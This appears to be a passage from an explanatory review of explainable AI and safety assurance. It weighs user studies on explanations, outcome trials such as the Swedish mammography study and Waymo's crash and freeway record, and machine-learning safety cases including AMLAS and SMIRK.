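| Explanation shown | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
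|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations were somewhat more cautious about the faulty model, but they still rated it around 3, the middle of the scale. They rejected the model only when they had both a warning and concept scores, which measure how much a model depends on an idea the user has named, such as "stripes". In the husky experiment of 2016, by contrast, explanations led nearly all the students to notice the snow. But snow is easy to see and name, and the pictures had been chosen to include it.

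Explanations are therefore more useful for checking for a suspected shortcut than for a general search. Researchers can also check for a suspected shortcut by examining the data directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a classifier can separate a dataset's COVID-19 images from its other images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. It can detect blur, which saliency maps often miss, but researchers must still think of a shortcut before they can test for it.

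### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

A faithful explanation may still fail to help the person reading it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that added up either two or eight weighted features. They all saw the same prediction for each apartment, but only some saw the weights.

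People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. However, they did not follow those predictions more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. They would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced the apartment. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, had the same result. The explanation was faithful because the weights fully described the model.

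The extra information probably caused the difference by distracting people. In the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out unusual apartments. The participants were members of the public, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms anyway.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied people working with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Working with the system improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice whether it was right or wrong.

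Explanations can lead a person to accept more of an AI system's answers, both right and wrong, without changing the person's accuracy. In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right 80 times. Without explanations, a person accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so the person is right 72 + 10 = 82 times. With explanations, the person accepts 76 right answers and 14 wrong ones, and is right 76 + 6 = 82 times.

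DARPA's summary of its own research reported more encouraging results for cases where the AI is wrong, but it is hard to weigh those results against these experiments without knowing the size of the effect.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on work that people do for a living. The study collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. It compared reviews done without an explanation to reviews done with one of eight variants of Shapley values, which differ in how they treat a missing feature. None of the variants reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58%.

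The accuracy estimates are imprecise. For the best variant, the data are consistent with anything from a modest loss to a substantial gain. The confidence result is still concerning, because people who feel surer without being more accurate have less reason to check. Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so the finding does not obviously benefit their employer.

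Training may not be enough to prevent overreliance. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians even after training in AI literacy. The review covers AI advice in general, not explanations specifically, and Sánchez notes that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies.

People can also ignore good advice. In Copenhagen, software that analyses emergency calls recognised cardiac arrests faster than dispatchers did and missed fewer. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers with the software did not recognise significantly more cases than those without it, because they rarely acted adequately on its alerts. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, suggest that dispatchers may not have trusted the software, which raised many false alarms and did not show what part of a call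 had triggered an alert. An explanation might have persuaded them to act on more of the true alerts. If the pattern Bansal and colleagues found applies here, they would also have acted on more of the false ones.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Slack and colleagues summarise the objection that post-hoc explanations are not necessarily faithful and that they present correlations instead of information about the original computation.

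Suppose a simple model imitates a complicated one and gives the same answer in 95% of cases. In the other 5%, it explains a decision that the complicated model did not make. If the two always gave the same answer, people could use the simple model instead.

Critics reply that interpretable models may be less accurate, though this depends on the data. The pneumonia model of 2015 was about as accurate as the best neural networks, but its inputs were facts that doctors already understood, such as a patient's age and asthma, whereas a single pixel has no such meaning. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, say that linear models and decision trees often lack the capacity to handle medical images. Rudin's advice is therefore easier to follow for a loan application than for a scan.

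Critics also object that a model stops being interpretable when it gets too large. Amann and colleagues note that regressions, decision trees and rule lists are readable only while their complexity and inputs stay within limits. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million paths. A person could follow one of them but could not take in the whole tree.

The limit may be quite low for some people. In the apartment experiments, those who saw all eight weights guessed the model's predictions less accurately than the other groups, and their own price estimates were also less accurate.

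Both replies are good reasons to use a black box for some tasks, but neither makes post-hoc explanations more faithful. A hospital that needs a neural network to read scans still has to find out whether the explanations are reliable.

### What a method should pass before its output counts as evidence

There is no agreed standard for this, but the experiments suggest a reasonable minimum:

1. The explanations should change when every weight in the model is random, on a task where a faithful explanation would have to change.
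2. The method should find planted shortcuts in models similar to the one under study, and should rarely report them in models that do not use them.
3. Somebody should check each important claim by editing the input. If an explanation attributes a diagnosis to a marker, removing the marker should change the output.
4. If an assurance case claims that explanations help staff to catch errors, the developer should measure how many errors such staff catch with and without them.

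The first two requirements concern the method and the third concerns a particular explanation, so meeting one does not make up for failing another. The fourth is unnecessary if only the developers use the explanations, and they use them to look for faults that they will then confirm in other ways.

Many current benchmarks for faithfulness use deletion. They remove features in the order that an explanation ranks them and measure how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues calculate the score like this:

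score = 1 − (1/*d*) Σ [*H*(*x*ₖ) − *H*(*x*₀)] / [*H*(*x*_d) − *H*(*x*₀)]

Here *d* is the number of features, *x*ₖ is the input without its top *k* features, and *H* is the model's uncertainty. The sum runs from *k* = 1 to *d*, and lower scores are better. Suppose a model has four features, and removing them in order produces 80%, 90%, 100% and 100% of the total rise in uncertainty. The average is 92.5%, so the score is 0.075. A worse ranking might produce 10%, 20%, 40% and 100%, for a score of 0.575.

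An insertion test instead adds the features back and measures how quickly the model becomes confident. The two tests can rank methods differently. Of the eight variants of Shapley values, the one that replaces missing features with zeros had the best average deletion score, 0.11. Another had the best insertion score but a worse deletion score, 0.18, and its explanations were the most sensitive to small changes in the input. The scores varied so much between datasets and models that the 0.07 gap in deletion scores may mean little.

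The variant with the best deletion score was also the one people were least likely to rate as clear. More generally, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that such scores did not predict clarity or confidence. This is a good reason not to use them to measure how helpful an explanation is. They could still be good measures of faithfulness, since a false explanation can be clear.

Deletion also creates unusual inputs, which is a more serious problem. Slack and colleagues exploited the same weakness to fool LIME and SHAP. A model's reaction to an image with half its pixels missing may reveal little about how it handles a normal one. The Remove and Retrain (ROAR) benchmark retrains the model without the features that an explanation ranks highest. This makes the altered inputs less unusual for the model, but the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. Krishna and colleagues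 also point out that people often use explanations when they have no access to the model's internals.

Planted shortcuts avoid these problems because the researchers know the right answer in advance. But they know it only for models they built for the test, and a method that finds a planted hospital tag may still miss a subtler shortcut in a model that a hospital uses.

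## Checking outcomes instead of reasons, 2019 to today

Several philosophers and medical researchers have argued that good results can be enough to justify relying on an AI system. On this view, a hospital may use a thoroughly tested model that nobody can explain.

### The comparison with medicines

The philosopher Alex John London made this case in 2019 by comparing opaque models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. They judged both drugs by their effects on patients.

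London also argued that medical explanations are often less reliable than the treatments they are supposed to justify. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Many people also expected vitamins to prevent disease. Researchers tested beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths.

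London wanted regulators to limit each AI system to the specific tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He thought that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand could lead to deaths.

London's remedy for the pneumonia models that treated asthma as protective was to test a system on the exact decision it will support, in this case whom to send home. He did not think the case showed a need for readable models. A trial that sent home the patients the models rated low-risk would have exposed the problem, but only by endangering patients with asthma. The researchers in the 1990s avoided that danger because they had a rule they could read.

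The comparison with drugs has another weakness. A tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, but an AI model can react to incidental details such as a tag in the corner of an X-ray. Good results in one hospital are therefore weaker evidence about the next for a model than for a drug. Many AI products also reach the market with much less evidence than a drug trial provides. In *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026) report that American clearances often rest on unpublished past data from a single institution.

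### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, asked what could justify a doctor in believing the output of an opaque system. Their answer is called computational reliabilism. A doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by a program, for example, if the program is a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The formal version compares two probabilities:

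P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable process that was lucky so far)

This does not settle how reliable is reliable enough, and a short run of good results looks the same whether it came from reliability or luck. Durán and Jongsma therefore list four kinds of evidence for reliability, taken from earlier work on computer simulations:

- verification and validation
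- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of a model or some poor simplification in it
- a record of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation methods can replace this evidence. A heatmap comes from a second algorithm, and someone has to show that this algorithm describes the original one correctly before the heatmap can be trusted. This is a good objection to an untested method, but researchers can also check an explanation method by its results, as they did with planted shortcuts. Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. They write that computational reliabilism does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

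Marzyeh Ghassemi and two co-authors reached a similar position in 2021, starting from the failings of explanations. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) sets out their case. One difficulty is the "interpretability gap". A heatmap shows which part of a lung image mattered to the model, but not which feature of that part. Doctors are likely to assume the model used whatever they noticed there themselves. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi also worries that people trust explainable systems more even when those systems are less accurate.

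Ghassemi and her co-authors accepted that explanations can help developers build better systems, but to justify using a single output they preferred validation "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible", with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups do not bear more of the harm. Amann and colleagues note that the European Commission's experts considered explainability useful but not necessary for trustworthy AI, as long as developers made up for its absence with other kinds of transparency.

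### The Swedish mammography trial

A large trial in Sweden comes close to providing the evidence that London and Ghassemi wanted. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the AI group, software decided whether each examination needed one radiologist or two, and helped them detect cancers.

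| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

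The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 41% of the time. The trial therefore did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. It was designed to test the weaker claim that AI-supported screening is not much worse, which required ruling out a rate more than 20% higher. The interval's upper limit of 18% narrowly met that requirement.

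The difference in cancers detected at screening is better established, with a p-value of 0.031. The benefit of the extra detections is less clear. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, the control group probably had more cancers that neither screening nor symptoms revealed in time to be counted. Finding these earlier could save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can show how many were of each kind.

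Readers can accept the trial's central result without an explanation of the software. In this programme, radiologists using it found a larger share of cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, with the same rate of false alarms. The trial tested radiologists and software together, which matters because accurate software may not improve the work of the people using it, as the trial with Copenhagen's emergency dispatchers showed.

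But the result does not show that the software could work alone, or that a different product would do as well. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial used version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara. The result also does not rule out that the software relies on a shortcut that works only on images from the Swedish programme.

### Driverless cars and closed lanes

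Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In September 2026 the company reported that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 injury crashes over 271 million miles, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

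An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for humans, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that such comparisons are complicated because crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. Results also differ between cities, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

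On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV described such incursions as recurring, despite earlier corrective actions. On another freeway, a Waymo car had tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, but it paused freeway rides in the other areas where it offered them.

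The crash figures and the DMV's finding can both be right. A car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anything isn't counted as a crash. Even if some of these incursions injured people, the overall crash rate would barely change. To use invented numbers, if a car met a closure once every 100,000 miles and wrongly entered one in 20, Waymo's cars would enter about 136 closures over 271 million miles. If one entry in 50 injured somebody, that would add about three crashes to the 185, and the reduction would still round to 82%. Construction workers would still have good reason to object to a car that wrongly enters one closure in 20, however low its overall crash rate.

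The DMV's case against Waymo also rested on outcomes. It depended on what the cars did at closures, not on why they did it. Knowing why would be more useful for the repair. The earlier corrections evidently did not address every cause, since the cars kept entering closures afterwards. If engineers find out what the cars fail to recognise, they can aim the next fix at that. Either way, they will need to test the cars at many closures to show that the fix works.

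### The rule of three

A simple calculation gives an idea of how many tests are enough. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result does not affect the chance of another. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this probability to 5%:

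(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound *p* on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three.

If a car passes 300 closures correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To lower that upper bound to one in 10,000, it would have to pass 30,000 closures without a mistake. One failure in *n* closures raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would then need about 47,000 closures to reach the same rate.

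The rule also applies to harms that a trial never observed. The AI group in the Swedish trial had about 53,000 women. If none of them suffered a particular rare harm, its true rate could still be as high as one in about 17,700, or 57 cases in a programme that screens a million women. Similarly, if human drivers have a certain type of crash once every 100 million miles, driverless cars would have to drive 300 million miles without one to show that they do no worse. That is more than Waymo had driven as of its September figures.

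The assumption of independence is often wrong, which usually makes the evidence weaker than it looks. The three cars that entered the closure on Highway 101 belonged to the same fleet and faced the same cones and signs, so whatever misled the first was likely to mislead the others. For the same reason, a thousand cars passing one well-marked closure provide much less evidence than one car passing a thousand different closures.

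### Late results and changing conditions

Outcomes can take years to arrive. The last women joined the Swedish trial in December 2022, and Gommers and colleagues published the interval cancer results in January 2026. A default on a thirty-year mortgage may take much longer to appear.

By the time a system's outcomes have been checked, the system may have changed. A hospital that buys a later version of the software has to either assume that the updates did no harm or test it again. American regulators now let manufacturers describe the scope of future updates in advance and have them reviewed once, as Portincasa and colleagues explain. Manufacturers then don't need a new application for every change, but patients may use a version that did not exist when the original evidence was collected.

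*Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* recommends testing models on data from other institutions and on data collected after training, because good results on the original data may not carry over. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, differed in reliability between a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen.

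Explanations can help here by suggesting which changes matter. In the constructed X-ray example, staff at a new hospital knew from the explanation to count markers.

### A decision about one person

In the Swedish trial, about 15 of every 1,000 women without breast cancer received a false alarm. A woman with a positive screening result cannot tell from this figure whether hers is a false alarm. She can usually find out from further tests, so she may not need to know how the software works.

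When a bank refuses a loan, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so the decision can't be checked against its outcome. An applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs to know the reasons for it, and some laws give applicants a right to them.

Holm argues that patients often need reasons too. In an example from two other philosophers, an opaque system recommends a double mastectomy for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor knows the system is accurate but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives. Holm thinks accuracy is not enough here, because doctors should make such decisions together with the patient, and she cannot weigh a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it. He accepts that a doctor may sometimes defer to a well-validated system when the decision does not have to be shared with the patient.

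Durán and Jongsma reply to this kind of worry by separating the treatment from the algorithm. They want doctors to explain what each treatment would mean for the patient, and systems to offer several ranked options with their risks. They also agree that a trustworthy prediction does not determine what a doctor should do. Two doctors who are both trying to put safety first may respond differently to the same accurate warning that a premature baby is at risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. One gives antibiotics immediately, and the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

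Who is right about the woman with breast cancer depends on what evidence supports the operation besides the model's recommendation. If clinical trials show that the operation helps patients like her, the doctor can give her that reason without examining how the model works. If the recommendation rests on the model alone, she has a stronger claim to an explanation, because it could show that the model relied on something in her record that she knows is wrong. The explanation would have to be faithful to how the model reached its recommendation.

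### What outcome evidence can settle

Outcome evidence is the best way to find out whether a system works better than the alternative for a given group of people, in the way they will actually use it. A large randomised trial can show this even if the system is opaque. It can also detect harm to a particular group, if that group is large enough and researchers measure its outcomes separately.

Checking outcomes provides much less evidence about situations that were rare or absent in the test, the cause of a failure, or whether a particular answer is right. It also cannot settle whether a reason for a decision, such as a borrower's postcode, is acceptable.

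Good outcomes are not evidence that an explanation is faithful. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial from September 2026, recommends that researchers who have shown that a model predicts well then test whether its explanations are faithful, whether users understand them and whether patients benefit.

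## Explanations as evidence in safety cases, 2020 to today

An engineer who offers an explanation as evidence of safety has to state which claim it supports. Since 2020, researchers at the University of York and elsewhere have tried to identify these claims by fitting explanations of machine-learning models into safety cases.

### How a safety case is built

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. It starts from a broad claim that a system is safe for a stated use. Engineers break this claim into narrower ones until a test result, a record or an expert's judgement can support each one directly. The argument is the reasoning that connects the narrow claims to the broad one.

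Here is an invented and much shortened safety case for a smoke alarm in the bedroom of a child aged 5 to 12:

- Claim 1: The alarm will wake the child soon after a fire starts.
- Argument: To do this, the alarm has to detect smoke, make enough noise and wake a sleeping child. Claim 1 therefore holds if claims 2, 3 and 4 hold.
- Claim 2: The alarm detects smoke early. Evidence: laboratory tests with smoke.
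- Claim 3: The alarm produces at least 85 dBA at ten feet. Evidence: a sound measurement.
- Claim 4: The sound quickly wakes children of this age. Evidence: trials with sleeping children.

A high-pitched alarm could satisfy claims 2 and 3 but fail claim 4. If the engineer had left out claim 4, the evidence for the remaining claims would be sound and the alarm would still be unsafe, so reviewers have to check the argument as well as the evidence.

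Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, with rectangles for claims and circles for evidence. A small diamond marks a claim that still needs a supporting argument.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a process for building a safety case for one machine-learning component of a larger system. One of their examples is a component that recognises pedestrians for a self-driving car. The process has six stages:

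1. Decide what the component must do for the whole system to be safe. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, for example, the component must identify the people on or near it in their correct positions.
2. Turn this into requirements that engineers can measure on the model. It might have to detect people with an accuracy of at least 93%, place them within five pixels of their true position, and do so whatever their pose.
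3. Collect data, and show that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The developers get some of the data for training and testing, but never see the part reserved for verification.
4. Train several models, test them and choose one, recording the reasons for each decision.
5. Have people who are independent of the developers verify the chosen model, by testing it on the reserved data, by mathematical proof, or both.
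6. Put the model into the system, test the whole system in realistic scenarios and monitor it in use. If the model was trained for daylight, the car might measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

At the end of each stage, engineers fill in a template for that part of the argument. The six parts together make up the component's safety case.

Moving from stage 1 to stage 2 is difficult because nobody can measure a model's safety directly. Engineers have to use substitutes such as accuracy, which give equal weight to very different mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph, although each counts as one error.

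Stage 3 has a problem of scale. For a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign, Hawkins and colleagues consider seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical datasets will have gaps, and ask engineers to say where the gaps are and why the system is safe despite them.

In stage 6, the rest of the system can make up for some of the model's mistakes, for instance by taking a majority vote over several camera images. If a model classifies 80% of images correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five images will be correct 94% of the time. But consecutive images of the same person look much alike, so the real gain is probably smaller.

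Explanations play only a small part in AMLAS. Every safety case must include requirements for performance and for robustness (performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data). Interpretability becomes a safety requirement only if engineers can link it to a safety outcome. For example, a hospital might argue that doctors who can follow a system's reasoning will catch more of its mistakes, but it would need evidence that they do.

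### Arguing that a model is interpretable enough

In 2020, Ward and Habli proposed a template for the interpretability part of a safety case. Its main claim has blanks for the model, the kind of interpretability and the context. Engineers support that claim by arguing that they have the right method, context and format.

The right method explains what the audience needs to know and is faithful enough to the model. Context covers time, setting and audience. A diagnostic system may need to give doctors an explanation with every prediction, while a driverless car may need to produce one only after an incident. An explanation that engineers can generate in their office does not help a doctor who cannot see it in the clinic. The right format is one the audience can understand.

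The template leaves open how faithful is faithful enough, and many post-hoc methods have failed tests of faithfulness.

Ward and Habli applied the template to the DeepMind eye-disease system described earlier, with its tissue map between two neural networks:

| Part of the template | Argument for the eye-disease system |
|---|---|
| Right method | The system first maps the tissues and then makes a diagnosis, much as clinicians do, so they can follow its overall logic. |
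| Right context | Retinal clinicians get the map in the clinic, together with each diagnosis. |
| Right format | The map is part of clinicians' normal work, so they know how to read it. |

Ward and Habli claim that the logic of the whole system is transparent, not that either network is. They regard the method as faithful by definition, because the explanation is the system's own structure. This is correct to the extent that the second network works from the map, so a clinician can inspect its input. But the clinician can't see which features of the map the network used. If it relied on a quirk in how the first network draws one tissue, the clinician would see only an ordinary map and a plausible diagnosis.

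The claim about format is easier to test. Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking whether clinicians can interpret the maps without seeing the diagnoses.

A safety case would still need separate evidence that the diagnoses are right. Hawkins and colleagues describe a comparison in which the system classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, and one of the eight specialists did so 20 times.

### Taking patients off a ventilator

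Jia and colleagues went further by applying several explanation methods to one model and recording where each result belonged in a safety argument. Like the two networks compared earlier, the model predicts when an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long causes the patient discomfort and prolongs the risk of pneumonia. The safety requirement was a timely prediction of readiness.

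The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and the model used 25 facts about each patient. To choose a type of model, the researchers compared six on the same data:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.923 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | 0.808 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 0.748 |

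They chose the convolutional network, a type best known for analysing images, and accepted that they would need post-hoc explanations. If the figures are right, logistic regression would have been much less accurate. But the random forest did worse than a single decision tree, which is odd because a random forest combines many trees and usually does better. The alternatives may not have been fully tuned, in which case an interpretable model would have lost less accuracy than the figures suggest.

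The researchers then had to decide whether to train on patients whose breathing tube was reinserted within 48 hours. Some of these tubes had probably been removed too early, so the records might train the model to predict that patients were ready to come off the ventilator when they were not. Jia and colleagues trained one network with these patients and another without them. Overall accuracy hardly differed, so they picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without the reinserted cases correctly predicted that this patient should stay on the ventilator.

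To find out why the other network was wrong, they used influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test patient would change if one training patient counted slightly more:

influence of *z* on *z*_test = −∇*L*(*z*_test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

*L* is the model's error on a patient, and ∇*L* describes how that error changes as the weights change. *H* is a matrix describing how the training error curves around the final weights. A positive result means the training patient *z* made the prediction for *z*_test worse.

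Three of the 15 most harmful training patients were failed cases, and among the most influential failed cases, more were harmful than helpful. The researchers therefore left out all failed cases. The decision is medically reasonable, but these counts are weak evidence for it. If failed cases made up a fifth of the training data, three out of 15 is what chance would produce. There may also be patients for whom the other network was right. Comparing the two networks on every patient where they disagreed would have been a better test, and it would not have required an explanation.

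To validate the finished model, Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT to rank its 25 inputs by average influence. The top five were the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. Clinicians agreed with the ranking, and several of the top inputs also appear on a published checklist for this decision.

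The ranking also raises the question, which they did not pursue, of whether the model is partly predicting what the doctors are about to do instead of whether the patient is ready. Clinicians choose the ventilator's mode, and may change it when they already think a patient is improving. Similarly, asthma looked protective in the pneumonia records because of how doctors had treated it. A clinician may find it reassuring to see the mode near the top of the list because it reflects clinical judgment, but that is also why it could be a problem.

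The researchers used counterfactual explanations to assess robustness. One patient was a 78-year-old woman for whom the model strongly predicted continued ventilation. The researchers generated three altered versions of her record that reversed the prediction. All three included a successful trial of unaided breathing, a different ventilator mode and a lower pressure setting. The smallest alteration changed five inputs, which the researchers took as a sign that the model was robust for this patient.

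The examples show that changing five inputs is enough to reverse the prediction, but not that four would be too few, since the search may have missed a smaller change. Showing that the prediction is robust would require ruling out every smaller change. Jia and colleagues do say that one patient is not enough to show that the model is robust in general.

Their safety argument puts these results in the following places:

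| Claim | Evidence | State of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None in this study | Not developed |
| The choice of model weighs performance against explainability | Comparison of six models | Supported |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influential patients | Partly supported |
| The software is technically sound | None in this study | Not developed |
| The model performs well | AUC | Supported |
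| The model relies on clinically valid factors | DeepLIFT ranking, medical literature and clinicians' views | Supported |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Partly supported |

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety". They add that clinical trials will often be necessary before doctors use such a model. Nobody had used this one on patients. The table supports their conclusion. Explanations contribute to three of the seven claims, and the researchers say that two of those need more evidence.

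### A safety case without explanations

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They followed AMLAS and believed they were the first besides its authors to apply all of it. SMIRK does not produce explanations of its models' outputs.

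When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an anomaly detector compresses the image to 1,024 numbers and tries to rebuild it. A poor reconstruction means that the image is unlike the training images, and SMIRK then rejects it. Simple rules also screen out absurd detections, such as flying pedestrians. Borg and colleagues call these checks a safety cage. They added it mainly to prevent the car from braking for something that isn't a person, since the driver would have no chance to counteract the braking.

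The evidence begins with the stated conditions of use: a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements and the plans for the data. Automated checks then confirmed, for example, that the images showed people at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. Engineers who had not helped build the model tested it on 208,884 new images, containing simulated people who had not appeared in training.

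| Measure | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian detector produced too many false detections by itself. The anomaly detector solved this problem, but made SMIRK miss far more real people.

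Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but the last row of their results table does not match the written requirement. The requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of five-image runs, while the table applies a limit of 3%. The complete system failed by the written limit, though this may only be a slip in the text. Outsiders can spot the discrepancy because the team published the whole case, which few companies do.

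With the anomaly detector on, SMIRK's misses rose from 74 to 87 for the one woman in these images and from 54 to 2,600 for the one man. Each appeared in about 67,600 images, so SMIRK missed him 3.8% of the time and her 0.1%. He was a construction worker, and nobody dressed like him had appeared in the training data. SMIRK's design makes a rejection permanent, so a single unfamiliar image could stop the car from braking for him at all.

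His clothes are a likely cause, but the counts can't confirm this. An explanation, such as a picture showing which parts of the image the anomaly detector failed to rebuild, could help the engineers decide whether to add people in work clothes to the training data. They would then have to repeat the test to see whether the change worked.

The last evidence came from simulated drives. The team chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations, so that every pair of conditions occurred together at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. SMIRK also passed a second set of 25 with slightly different values. Even if all 50 drives were independent, SMIRK could still fail to brake up to 6% of the time, by the rule of three. The evidence is weaker than that because the drives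 were so similar.

In the simulator, SMIRK never braked for the wrong object, but the only wrong objects tested were spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. Borg and colleagues list the limited validity of such examples among their main lessons. Their evidence does not show how SMIRK would respond to a deer, and they say that nobody should ever use the system in a real vehicle.

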